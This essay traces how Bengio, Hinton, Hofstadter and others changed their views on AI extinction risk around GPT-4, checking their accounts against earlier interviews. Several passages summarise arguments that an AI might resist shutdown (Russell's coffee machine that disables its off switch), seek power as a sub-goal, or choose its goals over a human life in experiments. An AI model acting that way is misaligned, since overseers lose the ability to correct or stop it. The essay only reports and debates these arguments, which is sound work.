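Neither confidentiality nor slow thinking fits Gates very well. By March he could write freely about what he had seen six months earlier. He raised the possibility that AI might escape human control, but added that the problem was no more urgent than before the recent advances. GPT-4 changed what he thought AI could do, but by his own account it did not change his view of that danger. When he signed, he was repeating a concern about superintelligent machines that he had stated publicly in an online question-and-answer session in 2015.

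### Impressed without being afraid

In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), Caplan said that GPT-4 had advanced far more quickly than he expected and that he had rethought his view. He now expected larger economic effects, and sooner, but he had previously expected so little that the effects could be ten times as big "and still not be huge". Asked whether people should be excited or worried, he answered "excited, overall".

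He found the argument for extinction bizarre. He said the pessimists imagine an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit and then ask how anyone could stop it. He saw no reason to believe such an AI would exist, because nothing else had ever been infinite. This version of the argument is easy to reject, since a machine would need only to be much more capable than people, not infinitely so. Still, GPT-4's exam results were not relevant to his objection. He had also bet Yudkowsky that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2030, and had paid him in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect if he won.

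Steinhardt is an example of the reverse. His July 2022 forecasts had anticipated the next year's test scores fairly well, and he signed the extinction-risk statement. LeCun was not impressed by ChatGPT's novelty and did not sign, while Horvitz was awestruck and signed. Hinton and Bengio both described changing their minds in 2023 about the danger as well as the technology. Evidence that GPT-4 surprised someone therefore does not show that it worried them.

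Caplan's later bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, shows that his view of AI's larger consequences had changed little. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan still doubted that AI would do anything dramatic soon. He will pay $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it. Otherwise he will receive $1,000. He breaks even if the combined chance of those outcomes is one in six, so he presumably thinks it is lower. (He could accept a slightly higher chance, because $5,000 would matter less to him in a world four times as rich.) Karnofsky signed the extinction-risk statement.

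## Yoshua Bengio's account of changing his mind

Yoshua Bengio signed both statements and has described in unusual detail why he did. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay, he says he changed his mind in the winter and spring after ChatGPT's release. Readers can check much of his account against several interviews he gave about the dangers of AI before the essay.

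### From Russell's draft to a new timeline

Bengio began working on neural networks in the 1980s. For most of his career, he writes, he thought of the work as pure science, because its results seemed far from human abilities. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published in 2019. Russell argues that people could lose control of very capable machines whose goals don't quite match human goals. Bengio says he understood this argument intellectually but had not fully digested what it meant emotionally for himself and his career.

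Bengio continued to believe that AI research was good for the world on balance. He thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries" away, and that it would probably work so differently from current systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found questions that made it produce nonsense. He took this as a sign that it was still far from *system 2* abilities, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning, which he had been trying to give neural networks for almost a decade. Within a month or two he had grown more impressed, and he came to think that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. Then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this with more computing power and more or better training, without a fundamentally new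 design. This was awkward for him because his own papers had argued that some ingredients were missing.

Bengio had also been developing, for over two years, a new way to train large networks that he thought might close the gap in reasoning. If machines had mastered language and he could see a possible route to reasoning, he thought human-level AI was unlikely to be centuries away. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

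That is a very large change. In the spring of 2023 he told the journalist David Remnick that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected something like ChatGPT in 10 or 20 years and human-level AI in perhaps 50. Suppose he had meant an even chance within fifty years, with the same risk of arrival each year:

chance within twenty years = 1 − 0.5^(20/50) ≈ 24%

The new estimate puts that chance at 90% or more, which raises the odds from about 0.32 to at least 9. That requires a likelihood ratio of at least about 28, compared with 5 for the invented researcher who went from 20% to 56%. Two chatbots could justify a ratio that high only if they had been nearly inconceivable on a long timeline. His own research may explain part of the change, or 90% may be too confident. The same essay warns AI researchers against overconfident statements. If he had said 60%, a ratio of about 5 would have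 been enough.

### Signing first, reading afterwards

Soon after signing the pause letter, Bengio explained why in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago," he wrote, adding that his opinion had changed because of an unexpected acceleration.

Bengio mostly stressed dangers caused by people. They could use the new systems to spread disinformation, power could become concentrated in a few companies or countries, and competition since ChatGPT might lead companies to abandon caution. He thought it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and treated dangerous autonomous systems only as a longer-term risk worth studying. He said he disagreed with much of what others had written about existential risk, and he found the harm to people alive today far more tangible.

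By August, Bengio was much more worried about losing control of AI, although OpenAI had not released anything stronger than GPT-4 in the meantime. He had started to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He cites AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue goals on the internet, and a talk that Hinton gave in May about the advantages of digital minds over biological ones.

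So the new models appear to have shortened his timeline by March, while much of his alarm about losing control came later, from arguments. He may also have chosen reasons that readers in April would accept more easily than a robot rebellion. An argument counts as a cause of someone changing their mind when it is new to them, as Hinton's apparently was, but Russell's was not.

### What he had said and signed before

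Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter doesn't mention extinction, and LeCun signed it too, so signing it is little evidence of how worried anyone was. When Knight asked about machines taking over in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), Bengio answered that machines were "dumb" and that he worried more about people misusing them.

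In January 2017, Bengio attended the Future of Life Institute's conference on beneficial AI. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, Conn (2017) suggested to him that he had not been thinking about AI safety quite as much before the conference. "True," he replied, and said that the discussions had left a strong impression. He also signed the conference's principles. According to the institute's text, one of them is that AI systems that could rapidly improve themselves must be strictly controlled.

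That July, Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) announced a grant of $1.6 million over four years for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal to work on AI safety. A commenter on the forum post *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* called this a large change of mind, having found Bengio "pretty dismissive" three years earlier. Another commenter partly credited David Krueger, one of Bengio's graduate students, who later helped promote the extinction-risk statement.

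The concern Bengio had developed through a conference and a persistent student did not keep growing. A year later, in *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford asked him about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings of a self-improving superintelligence. Bengio said he was not concerned. He called the idea "science fiction as far as I'm concerned" and said such fears might be distracting people from problems they could act on. He would not guess when human-level AI would arrive, except to say that it would not be in the next few years.

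In the same interview he listed speech recognition, computer vision, machine translation and the Go-playing program AlphaGo as breakthroughs that he and his colleagues had not expected. So AI had surprised him several times without alarming him. By his account, 2023 was different because the surprise concerned language and reasoning, which he had regarded as the hard part.

By October 2019 Bengio was recommending *Human Compatible* on its publisher's behalf as "essential reading", according to CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019). Around the same time he debated with Russell and LeCun on Facebook, in an exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a machine that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has a button that disables a person who might switch it off. Since the machine can't fetch coffee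 when it is off, its best solution is to press the button, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. LeCun replied that people would have to be incredibly stupid to build such a machine without safeguards.

Bengio summarised both LeCun's and Russell's positions accurately. He was not sure people could solve the problem of mismatched goals, but he thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. Bengio thought research on the problem should start, but that machines of this kind were "not for tomorrow".

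The disclosure explanation fits this record badly. Bengio had a mild concern before ChatGPT, but he stated it under his own name, in front of a colleague who found it silly. In 2017 he openly signed a set of principles about superintelligence and accepted money for safety research, which someone afraid of ridicule would probably have avoided. He had also stayed in academia, so he had no employer in the AI industry to offend. He may still have been hiding his real view in 2018, when he called the danger science fiction.

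Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023, before Hinton went public with his concerns, and told TIME that the two of them had reached much the same conclusion without talking to each other.

### What he did next

Bengio also redirected his own work, which is a bigger commitment than signing a letter. In late August 2023 he told TIME that he intended to shift towards technical safety research. He went on to chair an international scientific report on AI safety, backed by thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Such a system would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and could check whether another system's proposed actions were dangerous.

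This conduct makes it hard to argue that he didn't mean what he said. By itself it can't date the belief, since somebody disclosing an old fear might also change careers. The comparison with his earlier conduct is more useful. In 2017 he told Open Philanthropy that he could productively use $400,000 a year for safety research, and for the next five years his main project was still to make neural networks reason better. Someone who had privately held his 2023 view of the danger would hardly have spent those years that way. (The new work also brought money and influence, so it was not all sacrifice.)

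His demands have grown since the pause letter, which asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025, he and Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The reasons he gives have changed too. In 2019 he discussed the possibility that an AI system would choose its goals over a human life as a hypothetical about coffee. He has since pointed to recent experiments, telling the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Futurism, that AI systems forced to make that choice might choose their goals.

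He has also become more hopeful about a technical solution. The Singju Post's introduction to one interview describes him as moving from deep anxiety to a more optimistic approach, centred on systems that are "safe by design". According to Stellar Moments' *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he was still warning of catastrophe in a French interview in January 2026 and arguing that the time for effective governance was running out. His new hope may be a response to his research results, but he is also building the systems in question. He told Remnick in 2023 that it is more comfortable to think one's own work is good for humanity, and that applies to his work at LawZero too. The earliest date in his 5-to-20-year range is 2028, so events have not yet tested it.

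### An argument known but not felt

Bengio had known Russell's argument about the coffee machine for about four years and could state it fairly, but by his own account it barely affected him until 2023. ChatGPT gave him no new information about whether the machine would press the button.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, examined changes of this kind in his May 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He starts from Bayes' rule, which implies that people who reason well can't expect their opinions to move in a particular direction. If they know that tomorrow's news will make them more worried, they should already be more worried today.

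Suppose that in 2019 someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%. They think there is a 50% chance that they will one day talk to a machine that reasons passably, and they know that if they do, they will put the risk at 20%. Their estimate in 2019 should then have been at least:

50% × 20% = 10%

The estimate should be at least 10% before the machine arrives and rise to 20% when it does. If it rises from 2%, most of the increase is a correction the person could have made in 2019.

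Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because their gut feelings respond to what they can see rather than to abstract arguments about future machines. He had noticed this in himself when recent AI systems made the danger feel more real, even though he had worked on the subject for years.

Bengio seems to have changed his mind partly because of new evidence and partly because he paid new attention to old evidence. His timeline shortened through ordinary updating, which he could not have predicted because in 2019 he did not expect machines to master language by 2023. His sudden distress at an argument he had already accepted was closer to new attention, and he writes that he had been "somehow looking the other way". He seems to have hidden the worry mainly from himself, whereas preference falsification requires people to know the view they are hiding from others.

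His calm in 2019 may have been reasonable if human-level AI was many decades away, since researchers would have had time to make it safe. He told Turner, in *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, that he had thought "we'd figure it out". But in 2018 he had told Ford that nobody had any clue when it would arrive. Someone with no clue must give some probability to ten or twenty years, so on Carlsmith's reasoning, Bengio should already have been at least somewhat alarmed.

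Bengio's family may explain part of the feeling. He mentions often thinking of his grandson, who was twenty months old in August 2023 and so was born around December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. The birth gave Bengio no new evidence about AI and did not lead him to sign anything in 2022. But once human-level AI looked likely within twenty years, it also looked likely to arrive during the boy's childhood or youth.

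The two parts of Bengio's change of mind give outsiders different kinds of evidence. His shorter timeline reflects what a leading researcher learned from new systems and his own research. He became distressed when he finally took an old argument seriously. His reaction counts in the argument's favour, but anyone could have examined that argument in 2019, and his distress doesn't make GPT-4 itself any more alarming.

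### Can he remember what he used to think?

People remember their own former opinions poorly. Goethals and Reckman (1973), in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, asked American high-school students about some thirty social issues, including busing pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they brought together small groups of students who agreed about busing, and another student, secretly working for the researchers, argued the opposite case and changed many minds. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. Students who had not been in one of these discussions remembered accurately, but those who had been in one remembered opinions close to their new ones. The group that had originally favoured busing recalled, on average, having opposed it.

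In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) found a similar error using a written text instead of a persuasive student. Participants said whether they thought spanking was an effective way to discipline children. In a later session, they read a one-sided article, stated their belief again and tried to recall their first answer. Participants were more likely to change their view if the article contradicted it, and their recollections tended to shift towards their current belief.

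Conway and Ross (1984) found the opposite error in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*. University students who had volunteered for a study skills course rated their own abilities, and then some took the course while others were put on a waiting list. About three weeks later, the students who had taken the course remembered their original ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not raise grades, but students expected it to help, and they could believe that it had by remembering themselves as worse beforehand.

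The results are compatible, because people who don't realise they have changed tend to assume that they always thought as they do now, while people who expect to have changed exaggerate the difference. The first error would make Bengio remember more early concern than he had, and the second would make him remember less. The second seems more likely here, since he was writing an essay about his change of mind and a former sceptic is more persuasive than someone who was always worried.

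The table compares some of his recollections with the earlier record.

| Subject | As he recalled it in August 2023 | What he said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| When human-level AI would arrive | Decades to centuries away | 2018: no date worth guessing, but not in the next few years |
| Losing control of AI, after reading Russell | Worth attention, but relevant only in a distant future | 2019: people might not solve the problem, but such machines were "not for tomorrow" |
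| Misuse of AI | He had looked the other way | 2016: worried him more than a machine takeover |
| Whether some code should be kept from the public | The question had never crossed his mind | 2019: feared that one foolish or greedy person could unleash dangerous AI |

His memory of the timeline fits the record, but he gave no number before 2023, so the fifty years and the "decades to centuries" can't be checked. He fairly describes his attitude after reading Russell. But he doesn't mention that he called the danger science fiction in 2018, even though he criticises people in the essay for ridiculing others' views as science fiction. The omission makes his change of mind look smaller, as the busing experiment would predict.

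He seems to have exaggerated how much his views on misuse changed. He had campaigned against autonomous weapons and warned about political manipulation for years, and in 2019 he feared that a single person might release a dangerous system, which is close to the question he says never crossed his mind. The essay mentions his earlier work on AI ethics but omits the 2017 principles and the safety grant, which makes him appear less concerned in the past than he was.

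The experiments are only a rough guide to Bengio's case. They tested students over a few weeks, mostly on opinions the students weren't publicly known for. Bengio had to think back several years to Russell's book but less than nine months to ChatGPT, and he could have reread his old interviews. He acknowledged in the essay that biases were probably still affecting his thinking.

Bengio's accounts differ. In the essay, he responded to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. TIME, which interviewed him later the same month, reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to it. When Turner asked him in 2024 why he had called for a pause, he said that thinking about his children's future had made him decide to act, and did not mention ChatGPT or GPT-4 in that answer. These accounts can all be true, but the earliest is the least likely to have changed in memory. In the explanation he published soon after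 signing the pause letter, he attributed his change of opinion to the unexpected speed of progress, and did not mention Russell's book or his family.

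## Geoffrey Hinton and Douglas Hofstadter before and after 2023

Unlike Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton worked in the AI industry. He was employed by Google from 2013 until the spring of 2023, and when he left he told reporters that he had changed his mind about AI and that he could now talk about it freely. The first remark is evidence that he updated his beliefs, and the second that he disclosed beliefs he already held. But he made some of his statements before he left, so their dates roughly separate the changes in his beliefs from what leaving Google allowed him to say.

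### A conversation at the Royal Society

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote speech at a conference at the Royal Society in London. The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian found him there talking to Nick Bostrom and reported their conversation in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Hinton thought AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless".

When Bostrom asked Hinton whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. He was not predicting extinction. Asked why he did the research anyway, he admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. A baby can control its mother, he said, because biology has wired her to respond, but less intelligent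 things otherwise had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He seemed about to say more when another scientist interrupted.

In this conversation, Hinton told a reporter, while he was a Google employee, that he was pessimistic about how people would use AI and doubted that they could control it, so it is hard to argue that Google had kept him quiet for a decade. He had also acted on an unpopular opinion in the 1980s, when he left an American university for Canada because he did not want Pentagon money.

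But a gloomy remark about the 2030s from the company's most famous scientist, in the middle of a race with Microsoft, could do real damage, whereas one about 2070 would do very little. A shorter timeline would therefore have given Hinton more to worry about and made it harder for him to say so while he worked there.

### The date moves closer

Hinton announced his new timeline before he left Google. The University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* quotes a March 2023 CBS interview in which he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but "Now I think it might be 20 years or less." Fox News' *Lawmakers consider regulations on artificial intelligence* quotes the same interview and describes him as working at Google.

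On 1 May, The New York Times (2023) reported Hinton's resignation. He told the newspaper he had once thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". The next day, MIT Technology Review quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views. In a Guardian interview that week, which Technology Times republished, he estimated that such machines were five to 20 years away, but he would not rule out one or two years, or a hundred.

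In March, Hinton recalled his old timeline as 20–50 years, and in May as 30–50 years or longer. The longest version fits the record best, because in 2015 he had named 2070 as the earliest possible date, which was still 47 years away in 2023. He seems, if anything, to have understated his change of mind, whereas people who announce one often exaggerate it. But he may have already shortened his timeline somewhat between 2015 and 2022, when AI improved a great deal. The questions also differed, since a machine could be "general purpose" before it was smarter than people.

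Hinton told the New York Times that when people used to ask how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, on the appeal of a "technically sweet" problem. The record supports this recollection too, since he gave Bostrom much the same answer in 2015.

### Why digital minds might be better than brains

Hinton had spent his career trying to understand how the brain learns, and he assumed that artificial networks would improve as they became more like it. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the Spectator, Lazarus (2023) quotes him as saying that for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on the subject, he had believed brains were better. Hinton gave two main reasons for changing his mind.

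One was how much language models know for their size. Both a brain and a neural network store what they learn in the strengths of their connections. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, gives Hinton's figures: about 100 trillion connections in a brain, against 500 billion to a trillion in the technology behind ChatGPT. Yet he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. In a talk on 3 May, reported by Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he put it at a thousand times. With that figure and a trillion connections, the model's advantage is:

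knowledge per connection = (100 trillion ÷ 1 trillion) × 1,000 = 100,000 times a person's

Even a few hundred times as much knowledge would make the advantage tens of thousands to one. Hinton suggested that language models might have a "much better learning algorithm" than the brain. The models learn by backpropagation, which he helped popularize in the 1980s. It works backwards from each error to calculate how much every connection contributed, then adjusts them all slightly. In his last years at Google, he looked for learning methods that could run on low-power hardware resembling a brain. These methods worked in small networks but fell further behind backpropagation as the networks grew. He began to suspect that the brain's method might be worse, and that his own lack of ingenuity was not the problem.

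The calculation is very rough, because nobody can count what a person knows, and much of the brain is used for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. Language models are also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they may hold more knowledge without learning more efficiently. Hinton answered that a trained system such as GPT-4 can learn new things very quickly. He conceded to the BBC that its reasoning was not yet as good as a person's.

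His other reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of a model, give each copy different material, and calculate how its connections should change. They then average the changes and apply them to every copy, so each copy learns from all the material. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to explain things to one another in words, which Hinton called "a slow and painful business".

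He compared it to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*). He also asked Lazarus to imagine a doctor who had seen 100 million patients. If 10,000 copies of a medical model each trained on the records of 10,000 patients and pooled what they had learned, each copy would have that doctor's experience.

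Hinton told the BBC that copies of a model share their knowledge instantly, which overstates what chatbots could do in 2023. Copies pooled what they learned only while developers were training the model. After its release, conversations did not change its connection strengths, so a copy of ChatGPT in Toronto learned nothing lasting from a conversation in London. But developers could save conversations and train the next model on them, which is much faster than educating another generation of doctors.

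Engineers had been training copies of networks in parallel for years before ChatGPT, and Hinton knew it. He had apparently not considered what it implied until he saw how well large models performed and asked why. Like Bengio, he combined new evidence with an old fact that he had not taken seriously enough.

### From a better mind to a dangerous one

The rest of Hinton's argument was older. He told Lazarus that people will let AI systems set their own sub-goals because this makes them more efficient. He said a system will soon find that more power makes almost any other goal easier to reach, and compared it to a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon so that its mother will pick it up. He also worried that if some AI systems made copies of themselves, the best at copying would displace the others, and being kind to people might not help a system compete.

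The New Yorker article that quotes Hinton in 2015 also sets out Bostrom's version of the argument about power, which resembles Russell's about the coffee machine. So the argument was available to Hinton, who discussed AI with Bostrom that day and gave his own reason to doubt that people could control something more intelligent. He told Lazarus in 2023 that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat before", which seems fair if ignoring a threat can include having a good argument that it is real but not pursuing it.

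In the earlier invented example, a researcher's timeline shortens while the conditional risk stays the same. Hinton's change was probably more complicated. If he had expected networks to improve only by becoming more like brains, he may have thought they would not far exceed human ability. A digital mind with a better learning method has no obvious limit near that level. The new view could have raised his estimate of the danger as well as shortening his timeline, but he gave no probability of catastrophe before 2023 to compare with his later ones.

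### PaLM before ChatGPT

When Lazarus asked what had changed, Hinton said he was shocked that PaLM, Google's own language model, could explain a joke. He did not name ChatGPT or GPT-4. He has said elsewhere that he made up a joke and asked PaLM to explain it, and that he had told people for years that AI would not be able to do this for a long time. So he had chosen this test before he saw the result, although the only evidence for that is his word.

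Google announced PaLM in April 2022, almost eight months before ChatGPT came out, but did not let outside developers use it until March 2023. Hinton could try it because he worked at Google. The New York Times dates his change of view to 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems using much larger amounts of data. In other interviews he has said his view changed at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2023 he recalled the joke as being from a few months earlier. Nothing he wrote at the time shows whether he changed his mind before or after ChatGPT's release.

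If Hinton had become alarmed by the autumn of 2022, he was already privately worried when ChatGPT came out, like the engineer with the GPT-4 prototype. If he became alarmed early in 2023, ChatGPT may have contributed. In May he told the BBC that GPT-4 knew far more than any person and could already do simple reasoning. PaLM had started to change his view, and by then GPT-4 was at least additional evidence for the new one.

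ChatGPT also gave Hinton evidence about how AI companies behave. He told Lazarus that Google had built chatbots "quite a long time ago" and had responsibly not released them, but that it had no choice once Microsoft had OpenAI's technology. A researcher who had expected the leading laboratory to wait until its systems were safe would have learned that winter that a competitor could force it to hurry. Hinton could have learned this even if ChatGPT's answers had not surprised him at all.

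### What he could not say at Google

In the same interviews, Hinton said he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he told MIT Technology Review. He told both Lazarus and the Guardian that anyone who works for a company inevitably censors themselves, even if it doesn't tell them what to say, and he did not claim that managers had silenced him.

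The table compares what he said before and after leaving.

| | Employer | When he expected AI to rival or surpass people | What he said about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Google | No sooner than 2070 | Governments will misuse it, and people may be unable to control it |
| March 2023 | Google | 20 years or less | Human extinction is "not inconceivable" |
| May 2023 | None | Five to 20 years | There is "a significant chance" of human extinction |

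Between the first two rows, Hinton's timeline shortened by decades while his employer stayed the same, so leaving Google can't explain that change. Between the second and third, his timeline barely moved, but he spoke much more openly about extinction. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, a forum post, gives the context of the March answer. The interviewer asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity and told Hinton he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed, put it somewhere between 0% and 100%, then said it was not inconceivable and added, "That's all I'll say."

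CBS recorded its interview on March 1 and broadcast it on March 25, so GPT-4 came out and Hinton left Google between the two interviews. GPT-4 may have made him more worried about extinction, but his timeline had already shortened before its release and barely moved afterwards. It seems more likely that he believed much the same thing in March and May and was more careful about saying it while Google employed him. Even in May, when Lazarus pressed him, he said he did not want to give a number, then offered 50% as the figure to use when you have very little understanding of what is going on.

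Hinton had signed neither the pause letter nor a letter about AI risks from current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The New York Times reports that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. But he also disagreed with the pause letter's demand, telling Lazarus there was no chance of a pause because China would not stop if the West did. He might therefore have declined to sign that letter even if he had already left Google. He signed the extinction-risk statement, which did not ask for a pause, within weeks of leaving.

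He also said he left because he found technical work harder at 75 and thought his praise of Google would be more credible from outside. In late 2025 he told TMTPost (*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*) that he had always planned to retire at 75. He said he timed his departure so that he could talk to the New York Times on 1 May, but did not leave just to speak freely.

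Hinton turned 75 in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. If he had planned to retire for as long as he says, he would have left Google at about that time whatever OpenAI had done. Without the new models, he would presumably have spoken about his older worries, autonomous weapons and political misuse. If he had stayed at Google after PaLM and GPT-4, he would probably have kept telling interviewers that AI was coming sooner than he had thought, as he did in March 2023, and avoided saying much about extinction. The models changed his view, and he could state it fully once he retired. Going by when he says his view changed, he had kept it partly to himself for between a few months and a year.

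### Hinton's later estimates

In an April 2025 interview with CBS, Hinton expected superintelligence in four to 19 years, and said there was "a good chance" of ten years or less. His 2023 range of five to 20 years ran from 2028 to 2043, and the new one runs from 2029 to 2044, so the dates had hardly moved. PPC Land, a trade publication, presents the new estimate as a significant acceleration. The "good chance" of ten years or less does suggest that he had come to favour the earlier part of the range.

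Later that year Hinton told TMTPost that he expected superintelligence sooner than he had before, because companies were putting so much money and talent into AI. But he was disappointed by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. He said it was a much smaller leap than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that it kept producing the claim that he had never won a Nobel Prize, though he won the physics prize in 2024. He evidently didn't treat every new model as a reason for more alarm.

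Hinton also changed his mind about whether a lack of new data would hold language models back. In May 2023 he thought that the models, having read everything on the web, might not get much further without people's private data. By mid-2026 he thought they could become "hugely smarter without a lot more data", according to Fortune (2026). If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, there is an error somewhere, and developers can use the contradiction to train the model. He predicted that AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade and thought it might rival Einstein within about twenty years.

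Hinton now usually puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10–20%, down from the 50% he mentioned to Lazarus, but he doesn't seem much less worried. He has explained that his own instinct is still about 50%, and that he lowers it because other people are more confident that they understand the problem. Averaging his published estimate with those of his colleagues therefore counts their views twice.

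His idea of a solution has changed more. In 2015 he gave the mother and baby as an exception to the rule that intelligent things don't take orders from less intelligent ones. They are now his model for safe AI. He told TMTPost that developers should try to give superintelligent systems something like a mother's instinct to care for her child, an idea he had held for only a few months.

### Hofstadter was already afraid

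Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, had no such constraint and had already voiced his fear. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher and his former doctoral student, opens her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) with a meeting at Google in 2014. Hofstadter told a room of engineers there that he was terrified of what they were trying to build. They were puzzled, because many of them had gone into AI after reading his *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

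Mitchell explains that Hofstadter mainly feared that intelligence, creativity and even consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce, not that machines would kill people. In his 1979 book he had guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion. A program that composed music in the style of Chopin well enough to fool trained musicians disturbed him even more. He thought that if a fairly simple machine could produce what he most admired in people, human minds would be much shallower than he had believed.

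In June 2022, Hofstadter was still unimpressed by neural networks. In an essay for The Economist that month, he described asking GPT-3 nonsensical questions, including when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 gave a date, and Hofstadter concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. The essay appeared less than six months before ChatGPT, so it is firmer evidence of Hofstadter's earlier views than Hinton's story about jokes is of Hinton's.

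By the end of June 2023, when the game designer Amy Jo Kim released an interview with him, he had changed his mind. He told her that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected AI to eclipse humanity soon. He had long thought that a mind needs loops in which it perceives and responds to itself, and he would never have expected deep thinking from a network that passes signals in only one direction. He said this showed how naive he had been. (A language model does take in each word it has written before it chooses the next, so it has a loop of sorts.)

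Hofstadter attributed his change of mind only partly to GPT-4. He described a series of shocks over several decades, including Deep Blue, Go programs and machine translation, all of which he had once thought far beyond computers. But nearly all of these had happened by June 2022, when he still thought GPT-3 was clueless. His opinion of neural networks seems to have changed in the year between the essay and the interview.

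Hofstadter's fear in 2023 was much the same as in 2014, although he now spoke more of machines leaving humanity behind. He had changed his mind about when this might happen, and he now believed that deep learning could bring it about. He told Kim that he might have accepted machines overtaking people over several centuries, but not within a few years.

Hofstadter's fear was public before 2023. It had appeared in the opening pages of a popular book by 2019, and he had organised public discussions of intelligent machines as early as 2000. A signature from him in the spring of 2023 could therefore have revealed only that he now expected what he feared to happen soon, which he had not believed a year earlier.

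## What other signatories said about why they signed

Journalists repeatedly asked Hinton and Bengio what had changed their minds, but few people asked less famous signatories. About a month after the pause letter appeared, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of its early signatories a related question, why they had signed. Most of those who answered had signed because they thought companies were releasing powerful AI systems too fast. They did not expect a pause or fear an apocalypse.

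### The pause letter's early signatories

Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because a message from an MIT address was likely to reach them. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions (26%). They spoke with 21 people and got the rest of the contributions through online forms. Their paper was only coursework, but everyone interviewed read and approved their own part, so the quotations are probably accurate. Interviewees could also have used that review to tone down what they had said.

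Few of these signatories had much hope of a six-month halt. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because technology leaders were saying publicly, for the first time, that AI was too important to leave to the free market. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

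Most of them also did not share the fears of catastrophe expressed in the letter. Vardi would not say whether doomsday was coming, only that it was "not upon us" and that there were present dangers to deal with, such as better phishing emails, political polarisation and the loss of white-collar jobs. Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT and had spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, worried most that countries would adapt the models for war.

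James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the few signatories who mainly feared extinction. He thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build powerful AI. The median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys had given an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance since 2016, so Koppel's argument would have applied long before GPT-4.

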